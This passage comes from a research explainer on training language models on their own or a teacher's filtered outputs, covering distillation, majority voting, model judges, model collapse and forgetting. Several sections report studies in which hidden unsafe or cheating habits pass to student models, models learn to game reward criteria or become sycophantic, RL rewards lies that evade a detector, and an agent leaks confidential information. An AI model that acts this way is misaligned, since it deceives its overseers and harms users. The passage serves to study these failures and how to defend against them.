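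The gap also persisted after a different model paraphrased every response. Further training on preferences between safer and less safe answers made all the students more careful, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified teacher. On-policy distillation passed on the disposition too, so DeepSeek's switch to that method for V4 would not by itself prevent this kind of transfer.

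The effect was weaker with teachers based on a Mistral model, and one student showed almost no difference. It also did not consistently extend to refusing harmful requests. Still, the design closely matches rejection sampling, and the students of the two teachers scored about the same on new knowledge questions. A developer comparing the two datasets only by accuracy would have no reason to prefer either.

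Agent data can pass on bad habits even without reasoning traces. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 sequences of tool calls, some with harmful steps such as shutting down another agent's process. Dixit then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them and tested it in a scenario where it could leak confidential information. The model leaked it 4.6% of the time before training and 24.9% after. Removing every harmful step from the training data barely lowered the rate, to 24.6%. Training instead on sequences that Gemini had written as harmless from the start gave a rate of 15.5%.

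This is the closest available substitute for the control missing from the GPT-4o-mini experiment, and it suggests that removing the reasoning would not always be enough. But the comparison is loose because Dixit cut steps out of harmful sequences, which could leave odd gaps, whereas rejection sampling discards the whole output. The leaking test also used only one scenario prompt.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a similar result for a teacher with an unsafe habit. The teacher performed only safe tasks that gave it no reason to use the habit, and strict keyword filters cleaned the data, but the student still acquired the habit. The paper warns that a filter can itself leave a pattern across the dataset that checking examples one at a time would not reveal.

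### Retraining the base model on its descendant's outputs

The usual final supervised stage meets the shared-origin condition almost exactly, because the student starts from the same model as the RL teacher did. Restarting from that model helps leave behind unwanted habits that RL put into the parameters, but hidden habits also pass most easily through text when the teacher and student share a starting point.

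None of these experiments measures the effect in a full-scale final supervised stage, and Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established its importance in production. It could be weaker there because a real dataset mixes outputs from several sources, as R1's did, and because a long RL run may move the teacher much further from the base model than the small steps the theorem covers.

The effect could also be stronger with real data, because a real dataset can hold hundreds of thousands of long reasoning traces from a single teacher, while many of the experiments used short sequences of numbers. Real outputs can also mention the habit openly, as GPT-4o-mini's traces did. A developer could test this by fine-tuning the same base model separately on correct outputs from two RL checkpoints that differ in one known habit, then comparing the students.

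### Reversing the prompts

The GPT-4o-mini experiment took outputs written under an instruction to cheat and presented them as responses to a neutral prompt. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes the reverse method, in which the developer generates outputs with a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, then trains on them as if they were responses to a prompt that permits it. An honest output then becomes an example of behaving well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour.

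The researchers tried this on a process much like rejection sampling. They drew 50 outputs per prompt from GPT-4.1-mini, selected the best using a criterion that was easy to game, and fine-tuned the model on those. Ordinary training made the model game such criteria more, while training with the reversed contrast reduced the gaming to below its level before training. A general instruction about overfitting to the criteria worked better than one describing the exact exploit, so a developer may not have to predict each exploit.

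The method also reduced special-casing in a coding task where one of the three visible tests was wrong. In a third experiment, the researchers ran three rounds of filtered training on Qwen3-8B-Base with a score that rewarded flattery as well as quality. The reversed prompts kept the model from becoming more sycophantic without lowering quality on the prompts that invited flattery.

Results on deception were less convincing. The researchers used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that favoured lies that a detector missed. When the detector caught 70% of lies, recontextualization reduced lying, but the researchers later found that random prompts worked about as well, because of a quirk in how their version of GRPO handled altered prompts. When the detector caught 95% of lies, ordinary training did better than recontextualization. The conference abstract does not include deception among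 the four misbehaviours it says the method prevents.

The method can make a model worse at following instructions, since it trains the model not to do what the prompt permits or requests. In the flattery experiment, the model scored about 2% lower than an ordinarily trained one on a test of following precise instructions. If the method were applied to a final supervised stage, it would also depend on the RL teacher following the instruction to behave well, which a teacher that learned to cheat during a long RL run may not do.

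### Choosing a different base model

A developer could instead train a student from a different base model, which should block signals that only a related model can pick up. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly.

This remedy does not stop habits that another model can pick up from the text. GPT-4o-mini's honest traces increased cheating in GPT-4o, and the dispositions in Tang and Yen's experiment passed from Qwen3 to Granite. DeepSeek trained its smaller Llama-based models on the same samples as R1, so they may have escaped some of the teacher's hidden habits but not the ones visible in its reasoning. The remedy is also expensive for a main model, because the developer would need a second base model of similar quality.

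Recontextualization lets the developer keep the base model and deals with visible habits directly, but the developer has to describe the misbehaviour at least roughly. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, propose a method for traits that nobody has identified. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and look for the change in parameters that is most consistent across the runs. Their reasoning is that a hidden trait affects everything the teacher writes, while useful skills vary from task to task.

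The method recovered and suppressed animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter model with almost no loss of ability. An RL-trained teacher would be a harder case, because its habit of reasoning at length and rechecking its work may also appear in nearly every dataset. The method could then target behaviour the developer wants to keep.

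## When the model judges its own answers

Many prompts have no reference answer and no test suite. To train on them, a developer can keep the answer that most of the model's samples agree on, or use a language model to judge each output. Either way, the argument's third premise fails, because the check now depends on which answers the model, or a related model, already gives with high probability. If one of those answers is wrong and helps decide what the next model trains on, training makes that answer more likely. This effect is called confirmation bias, a term that Arazo and colleagues applied to pseudo-labelling in 2020.

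### A wrong answer with 60% of the vote

Suppose a model answers a question with A, which is wrong, 60% of the time and with B, which is right, 40% of the time. The developer draws many samples, treats the most common answer as correct, and trains the next model on the outputs that agree with it. All the kept outputs end in A, so the next model will answer A every time if it fits them exactly.

Drawing more samples makes this outcome more likely. A wins a vote among 15 samples 79% of the time, and a vote among 65 samples about 95% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for questions with two possible answers. If the right answer's share is at least $\gamma$ below one half, the majority of $m$ samples is wrong with probability at least

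$$1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

which approaches certainty as $m$ grows. Extra samples remove only the luck that might have let B win.

The same question has a different fate under other ways of choosing the training outputs:

| Outputs the developer keeps | Share of A after one round | Share of A after many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All of them, with unlimited samples | 60% | 60% |
| All of them, with a few samples per round | 60% on average | 100% or 0%, with a 60% chance of the former |
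| Those that match the majority of a large sample | 100% | 100% |
| Those that match a reference answer | 0% | 0% |

The mistake in the first row is an inherited habit. The student makes it as often as the teacher does because nothing selects for or against it, and the same is true of traits that pass through subliminal learning.

The second row shows a simple case of model collapse, the loss of variety or distortion that can build up when each model trains on the previous model's outputs. Here, chance alone causes it. If B happens to come up less often in one round's samples, the next model starts from that lower share, and eventually one answer disappears. The right answer survives 40% of the time, compared with almost never under majority voting.

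Psychologists use "confirmation bias" differently, to mean the tendency to look for evidence that supports a hypothesis instead of evidence that could refute it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models for this bias with a game from a 1960 psychology study. The player sees three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, that fit a hidden rule, and proposes more triples to discover the rule. A player who suspects "even numbers" and tests only even triples may never find out that any increasing numbers fit. The models often tested triples that fitted their current guess, and prompting them to try counterexamples raised their average success rate from 42% to 56%. This bias concerns how a model gathers evidence and can appear without further training, whereas the 60% answer takes over without the model looking for evidence at all.

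### When agreement is a good sign

Majority voting works if the model's mistakes differ from one another. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of ten wrong answers 7% of the time, the right answer easily wins a vote over many samples. The vote can fail when the model often repeats the same wrong answer.

*Beyond Rejection Sampling*, the paper that introduced the Trajectory Fusion method, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's wrong answers were generally more varied on problems it failed more often, with a correlation of 0.55. On some problems, though, the model kept repeating nearly the same wrong answer. The paper does not report how many problems drew a repeated mistake, so a developer cannot use its figures to estimate how much bad data a vote among the model's answers would let in.

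Varied errors do not guarantee a correct majority either. On the problems that the model almost always failed, about 18% of the total, the right answer hardly ever wins because it hardly ever appears in the samples. A developer can remove most of the scattered errors by discarding questions without a clear winner, but repeated errors remain because they produce a clear winner. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty.

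Wang and colleagues note that without outside supervision, a developer generally cannot identify a wrong majority, because a wrong answer can win the vote as decisively as a right one. Their method makes smaller updates on questions where the vote is split. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings, but it addresses errors from random sampling, not errors the model makes consistently. Tencent's agreement filter for *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* is safer because each output must also pass a check against a reference answer.

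### What a judge adds

A judging model can improve on a vote, but only if it accepts right answers more often than it accepts the particular mistakes the teacher makes. Let $q$ be the share of the teacher's outputs that are right, $a_R$ the rate at which the judge accepts right outputs, and $a_W$ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Treating correctness as the habit in the earlier filtering formula gives the odds that a kept output is right:

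$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{a_R}{a_W}$$

In the example above, 40% of the outputs give the right answer, B, and 60% give the wrong answer, A. If the judge accepts 90% of the B outputs and 30% of the A outputs, it keeps 36 right outputs for every 18 wrong ones, so 67% of the kept outputs are right. If it accepts 90% of both, the share stays at 40%. If the judge is also biased towards A, accepting 90% of the A outputs and 60% of the B outputs, the share falls to 31%.

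A judge's average error rate can hide this problem. Suppose half of a teacher's wrong outputs contain unrelated mistakes and the other half contain one recurring mistake that the judge also makes. If the judge accepts 5% of the first group and 90% of the second, it removes more than half of the wrong outputs, but about 95% of the wrong outputs left for the student to train on contain the recurring mistake.

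Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how judges perform in practice, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks covering logic, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. The judges saw a problem and a proposed solution, with no reference answer. The researchers measured a judge's usefulness as the share of accepted outputs that are right minus the share of all outputs that are right. This difference is positive only when $a_R$ exceeds $a_W$. In the three cases above, it would be +27, 0 and −9 percentage points.

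Models gained least from judging their own outputs, somewhat more from judging outputs of other models in the same family, and most from judging outputs of models in other families. A judge accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the ones it was judging. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

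Lu and colleagues also compared models before and after reasoning training, which included GRPO. In both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the training made models better at solving problems and at judging answers from other model families, but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have already done much of their checking while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An RL-trained teacher looks like a poor choice to judge the dataset it generates for a final supervised stage, because the mistakes left in its outputs are often ones it has already missed when rechecking.

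### Do models favour their own writing?

A judge may accept a related model's wrong answer because both models make the same mistakes, or because it prefers outputs like its own, regardless of quality. This preference is harder to measure, since a model may also score its own outputs highly because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with separate "gold" judgements of the same responses.

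Models differ in how much they favour their own answers, so a developer would have to test the particular model used as the judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no preference for their own responses, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested judges from the Llama, Qwen3 and Sarvam families and found no significant family preference in any of them.

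The scores a model gives its own work can also drift upwards without any training. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models repeatedly criticise and revise their own outputs, keeping a revision only if the model scored it higher. In one case, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that used to have diabetes as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes". After two revisions the translation still contradicted itself and a human rater still deducted 11 points, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect score. Across 50 translations, GPT-4 overrated its work by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale at the start and by 14.6 after ten rounds, while the human scores did not measurably improve. Only one person rated these translations, but an automatic comparison with reference translations showed the same pattern. Accurate feedback from outside the model reduced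 the bias.

### A judge from another company

Replacing the judge with a model from a different family should help, but it does not make the judge independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, two models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they shared neither company nor architecture.

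Kim and colleagues also used the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key for the others. Wrong answers that matched the judge's counted as right, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge. The inflation was often largest for models from the same company as the judge. Models more accurate than the judge lost marks on questions the judge got wrong.

Similar overlaps appear outside general-knowledge tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one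 model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

These studies mostly compare short answers and forecasts. Two models may differ more on a long derivation, where a judge can find a specific faulty step. Still, a judge from another company protects least against the misconceptions that most language models share.

### Why a reference answer or a test breaks the loop

A program that compares outputs with a correct reference answer never accepts A, however often the model gives it, so $a_W$ in the formula is zero for that mistake. The model's confidence affects how many samples the developer has to draw to find a B, but not which samples pass. Tests do the same for code, as long as they cover the case the model gets wrong.

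This protection depends on where the reference or test came from. If the model wrote the answer key, it is still judging its own answers. DeepSeek had a model help write the tests for R1's warm-up data, but checked them against contestants' submissions, so human-written code could expose that model's misunderstandings.

A reference answer can also make a closely related judge much safer. DeepSeek-V3, which judged some of R1's outputs, was trained from the same base model as R1. Without a reference, V3 would have had to rely on its own judgment of a closely related model's work, a setting where Lu and colleagues found smaller gains than between unrelated families. With a reference, it only had to check whether two answers matched. V3's own judgment probably mattered more for the reasoning, since it may accept a wrong step if it would make the same mistake and the final answer matches.

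Some tasks without a reference answer still allow an independent check. For example, a program can easily verify a completed Sudoku grid, even when the puzzle is hard to solve. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* proposes giving more weight in the vote to answers that pass a check with outside tools. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from judging in mathematics and logic than in factual subjects, where verifying an answer takes roughly the same knowledge as producing it. If a model has learned a false date, it can't discover the error by calculation. For such questions, and for essays or advice, the developer needs a source document or a person with the relevant knowledge, and if neither is available, it is safest to leave the prompt out.

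### Training on the majority vote

Several teams have trained models without any outside check on their answers. Most used RL, so their results apply only partly to supervised training on a fixed dataset.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, drew 32 outputs per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and rewarded those that matched the majority answer. They compared this with RL that rewarded matches to the correct answer, on three sets of math problems. On two sets, rewarding the majority answer gave peak results about as good as rewarding the correct one. On the third, a harder set called DAPO, its accuracy on new problems rose just as quickly at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then fell sharply, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

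The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, because the model had found an easier way to make its samples agree. It wrote a string of nearly random tokens, then gave the same final answer to almost every problem. In the 60% example, the model settles on a wrong answer to a single question, but rewarding agreement can also lead it to give the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early and using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when, which reintroduces an outside check.

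He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with other rewards that a model can give itself, such as its confidence. They showed mathematically that these methods all sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps when its confident answers tend to be correct and does damage otherwise. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model, not on engineering choices. Training on small, specialised datasets avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial majority answer to every question was wrong. Rewards based on tasks that are easier to check than to solve kept improving the model without the same collapse, although the researchers call that evidence preliminary.

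The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several safeguards, including filtering out uncertain votes and intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the samples. These safeguards reduce confirmation bias, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

There is less evidence from supervised training. Huang, Gu and colleagues reported in 2023 that a large language model improved after fine-tuning on its own majority answers. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) tried a similar method on a small model that reads product images and text. The researchers had the model generate seven answers per item, fine-tuned it on the consensus and repeated the cycle, but its accuracy fell. They suspect that the model's answers were too alike, so each round reinforced its early mistakes, but did not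 test that explanation.

### Why wrong votes sometimes do little harm

Majority voting succeeds early on even though it rewards popular mistakes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. An RL step adds up the changes computed from many prompts and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In the paper's measurements, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that prompt. A wrong vote therefore matters mainly if it pushes the parameters in the same direction as other wrong votes.

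One check compared the updates that different labels would produce from identical outputs. Randomly reversing 20% of the correct labels left the update's overall direction unchanged. Reversing the same share by a consistent rule, with the longest right answers marked wrong and the shortest wrong answers marked right, lowered the alignment to 0.29, on a scale where 1 means the same direction as correct labels and 0 means an unrelated one. When the rule reversed 31% of the labels, the update pointed partly away from the correct direction. Errors from majority voting affected the update much as random errors did.

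Training on majority votes even corrected some majority answers that were wrong at the start. Of 134 hard problems that Qwen3-4B-Base did not train on, 66 initially had a wrong majority answer. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. This is possible because a model can learn better methods from other problems and apply them to these.

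Training on correct labels still gave the better final result. On a broader set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with labels from voting and to 84.5% with correct labels. The training runs were short and used a single model, from a family known to improve even with meaningless rewards. Errors were also building up slightly faster than expected by chance.

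This result is less reassuring for a final supervised stage, where a fixed teacher supplies the labels and the student may train on the same data two or three times. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen starting model were almost as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the correct update. They also expect problems when training repeats the same prompts until their errors accumulate, and when many prompts share one misconception. A false formula, for example, produces related mistakes in every problem that uses it.

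### Repeated generations

If a student trains on everything its teacher writes, the best it can do is copy the teacher. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, use this to argue that self-imitation alone does not push a model toward better answers, so any gain has to come from something added to the training loop. Without such an addition, sampling noise slowly removes variety. They measure variety as the chance that two random samples differ, and show that it shrinks on average by a fraction $1/N$ per round if each model learns only from $N$ samples from the previous model. With 16 samples per question, about half the variety would be gone after 11 rounds.

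Outside information can prevent this. In their simplest model, each new distribution $Q_{t+1}$ mixes the old one with a fixed outside distribution $P$, such as correct answers:

$$Q_{t+1} = \alpha_t P + (1 - \alpha_t)\, Q_t$$

Each round multiplies the remaining error by $1 - \alpha_t$. The error approaches zero if the weights $\alpha_t$ add up to infinity, even if each one becomes tiny. Weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on leave a tenth of the original error after nine rounds and remove the rest in the limit. Weights of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too quickly, so half of the error remains. With finite samples, $N$ must also grow fast enough for $N\alpha_t$ to increase without limit, so that the correction outweighs the noise.

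A self-judging filter needs much stronger correction than this. Suppose correct answers make up 10% of the training mixture each round. If the developer keeps all the model's answers for the rest, the wrong answer A falls from 60% to 21% in ten rounds. If the developer keeps only the majority answer, A rises to 90% in the first round and stays there, because it wins every vote. Correct answers would have to make up more than half of the mixture to reverse this result. Wilson and colleagues found that real models also learn from other questions, so this arithmetic exaggerates how persistent a mistake is.

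The outside information can come from sources other than human-written text. Zenil and colleagues give the example of chess and Go programs that generate essentially all their own games, while the rules determine who won. Proof checkers and measured running times can play the same role. By this reasoning, a final dataset written entirely by a model can still improve that model's successor if references or tests determine which outputs are kept, at least in whatever they check.

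### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces a strange habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors through several generations of the company's models. The case shows how reusing outputs can keep a bias going. After GPT-5.1 launched, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. This seemed harmless, but staff and users noticed a much larger increase with GPT-5.4.

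The first clue was that ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. OpenAI then compared outputs from RL that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words, apparently because they often appeared in playful writing.

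OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the personality training, and describes a loop that could spread it further. The reward favours a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins, the model produces more of them, and those outputs enter the data for supervised fine-tuning. When staff searched GPT-5.5's supervised data, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". They also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

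OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI knew the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 although it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI instructed the model to avoid mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool.

The bias came from a reward, not from the model using a false belief about goblins to choose which outputs to keep, so this is not strictly self-judgement. The model's outputs then carried the bias into later training data. OpenAI does not report how much of the increase came from the supervised data and how much from RL alone. Separating the two would require training the same model with and without the creature examples. But the reward favoured the same kind of output across most of its datasets, and in Wilson and colleagues'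 experiments, consistent bias of this kind did not cancel out.

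## Effects on ability and training stability

The fourth premise of the argument for the final supervised stage is that copying the accepted outputs keeps the gains from RL and harms nothing else. DeepSeek published scores for R1 at each stage of its training, so readers can check what the student kept. Some developers, such as StepFun, describe the method as more stable than further RL. "Stable" can mean that scores hold up when training continues, that the model does not forget older abilities, or that its output is readable and consistent, and a model can be stable in one sense but not another.

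### DeepSeek-R1's scores by stage

DeepSeek calls the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Dev1 is the base model after training on the warm-up data, and Dev2 is Dev1 after the first full RL run. Dev3 is the result of the final supervised stage. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that this stage starts again from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Dev3 therefore learned from Dev2's outputs but did not start from its weights. A second RL run turned Dev3 into R1.

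The table combines scores from *DeepSeek-R1* and its supplement. The last column shows scores for DeepSeek-V3, the chat model whose fine-tuning data supplied much of the non-reasoning part of the dataset.

| Benchmark | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 39.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 | 90.2 |
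| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 59.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 36.2 |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 | 1134 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 | 49.6 |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |
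| DROP (reading comprehension) | 89.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 24.9 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 | 86.5 |

Dev3 matched or slightly beat its teacher, Dev2, on almost every reasoning and coding benchmark, although its training did not start from Dev2's parameters. The gains are small: AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 4.1-point gain there amounts to a little more than one extra problem. In the supplement's breakdown of LiveCodeBench by difficulty, Dev3 solved 33.2% of the hard problems, compared with 30.4% for Dev2, and the two models solved about the same share of the medium ones. Filtering shifts a dataset towards easy prompts, but here it did not visibly reduce performance on hard ones.

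The amount of data probably matters a lot. The warm-up stage also trained the base model on outputs from an RL model, R1-Zero, but used only thousands of examples. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME, while the resulting model, Dev1, scored 59.0%. DeepSeek attributes this loss to the small dataset, but it also had the examples rewritten, which may have contributed. Some of the loss was permanent, as R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad and R1 scored 78.8%.

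Outside reasoning, the results of the final supervised stage are mixed. Across all 20 benchmarks that DeepSeek reports by stage, Dev3 scored higher than Dev2 on 13 and lower on 7. The largest gain was in code editing, and the largest losses were on Chinese exam questions, short factual questions and reading comprehension.

DeepSeek credits the gains on AlpacaEval and Aider to the general and software-engineering data it added at this stage. That data may also explain some of the losses. Dev3's scores on C-Eval and SimpleQA are almost identical to V3's, and its scores on code editing, instruction-following and open-ended requests moved from Dev2's towards V3's. Dev3 may have learned V3's way of answering such questions along with the extra skills. This does not explain the DROP result, because Dev3 scored below both models.

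The second RL run recovered all three large losses. It rewarded correct reasoning, helpfulness, harmlessness and consistent language. These rewards are not an obvious way to teach a model new facts for Chinese exams, so Dev3 had probably kept most of the knowledge but become worse at using it.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of training on kept outputs, because DeepSeek made other changes between Dev2 and Dev3. It changed the starting parameters, widened the range of reasoning prompts, filtered for readability and added about 200,000 other examples. DeepSeek could run a cleaner test by fine-tuning one copy of the base model on the reasoning samples alone and another on the full mixture. To test whether the stage helps later training, DeepSeek would also have to run the second round of RL directly on Dev2.

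### Readability after the supervised stage

DeepSeek filtered mixed-language traces out of the dataset but still observed frequent language mixing during the second RL run, especially when the prompts covered several languages. It therefore kept a reward introduced in the first run, equal to the share of words in the reasoning trace that are in the intended language. This reward slightly lowered performance. The released R1 may still reason and answer in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

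DeepSeek also lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 for the second run, because higher temperatures produced incoherent text at that stage. The benchmarks in its stage-by-stage comparison don't measure readability, so it is hard to tell how much the supervised stage improved it. DeepSeek still needed a language reward after that stage, which suggests that clean data alone did not make the improvement last.

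### The same number of examples from a different source

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller but better controlled test in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, using open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. Their RL method, RLVRR, rewards a response for containing the key terms of a reference answer in the same order, and for passing automatic checks on features such as length and formatting.

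After training Qwen2.5-3B this way, they sampled from the resulting model and fine-tuned the original base model on its outputs. They compared this student with models fine-tuned on answers written by GPT-4o-mini. The scores are averages over five benchmarks:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.6 |
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 10,000 | 26.7 |
| SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 100,000 | 30.5 |
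| SFT on a supervised model's outputs | 10,000 | 25.0 |
| SFT on the RL model's outputs | 10,000 | 29.2 |
| RL | 10,000 | 31.1 |

A student model trained on 10,000 of the RL model's outputs scored 2.5 points higher than one trained on 10,000 GPT-4o-mini answers, but lower than one trained on 100,000 GPT-4o-mini answers. It scored 1.9 points below the RL model, so it kept about 91% of the RL model's improvement over the base model.

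Jiang and colleagues suggest that the student benefits partly because the RL model's text stays close to what the base model would write. Their control is evidence that closeness alone isn't enough. Students trained on outputs from a supervised version of the same model, which is also closely related, scored lowest of all the fine-tuned models. Most of the benefit seems to come from RL having improved the teacher. The comparison covers one small model and tests the source of the data more than the filtering.

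Training on the larger set of 100,000 GPT-4o-mini answers lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.8 to 60.4. The average does not show this drop. Training on 10,000 answers lowered the score only to 66.1, and RL raised it to 67.9. Jiang and colleagues report only the open-ended average for the student of the RL model, so it is unclear whether that student also avoided the drop.

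### Why some training causes forgetting

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much SFT and RL cause forgetting, in which a model gets worse at older tasks while it learns a new one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for each method, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on the unrelated benchmarks. SFT reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off.

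The supervised data in that experiment came from rejection sampling. For mathematics, Shenfeld and colleagues drew up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one with the correct answer. For chemistry, they did the same with GPT-4o. Keeping only correct solutions did not prevent forgetting when the teacher was an unrelated model.

What best predicted forgetting was how far training moved the model's outputs on the new task. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$:

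$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

This number is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. In a small image experiment, a curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. For the language models, it explained 71%. How much the parameters changed predicted forgetting much less well.

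The image experiment shows how two equally correct models can differ in this distance. A network is given a handwritten digit and must name any even digit if the image is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. If the original network gives each even answer a probability of 0.18 and each odd answer 0.02 for an image of a 4, it is right 90% of the time. Keeping only correct answers raises the probability of each even answer to 0.2. Supervised labels that always say "0" for even images would be just as correct, but would move all the probability to that answer. The divergence from the new distribution to the old one is 0.11 for the first change and 1.71 for the second.

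Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first result is general. Rejection sampling gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model that supplied the samples, at a distance of $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the pass rate. This distance is the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above, but the reversed divergence predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment.

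RL seems to cause less forgetting because it trains on samples from the current model, not because it trains on failures. A method that sampled from the current model at every step and trained only on the correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method that trained on stored outputs, including wrong ones, behaved like SFT. Supervised training can also limit forgetting if the data is close enough to the original model. For the image task, the researchers calculated the perfectly correct labels closest to the original model, and training on them caused less forgetting than RL.

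Shenfeld and colleagues ran a check that bears directly on the final supervised stage. They trained a model by SFT on data from an RL-trained model, and it matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. They describe this check alongside the image experiment, so it is thin evidence about large language models. The result fits their other findings, since the student was trained to copy a distribution that RL had kept close to the original model's.

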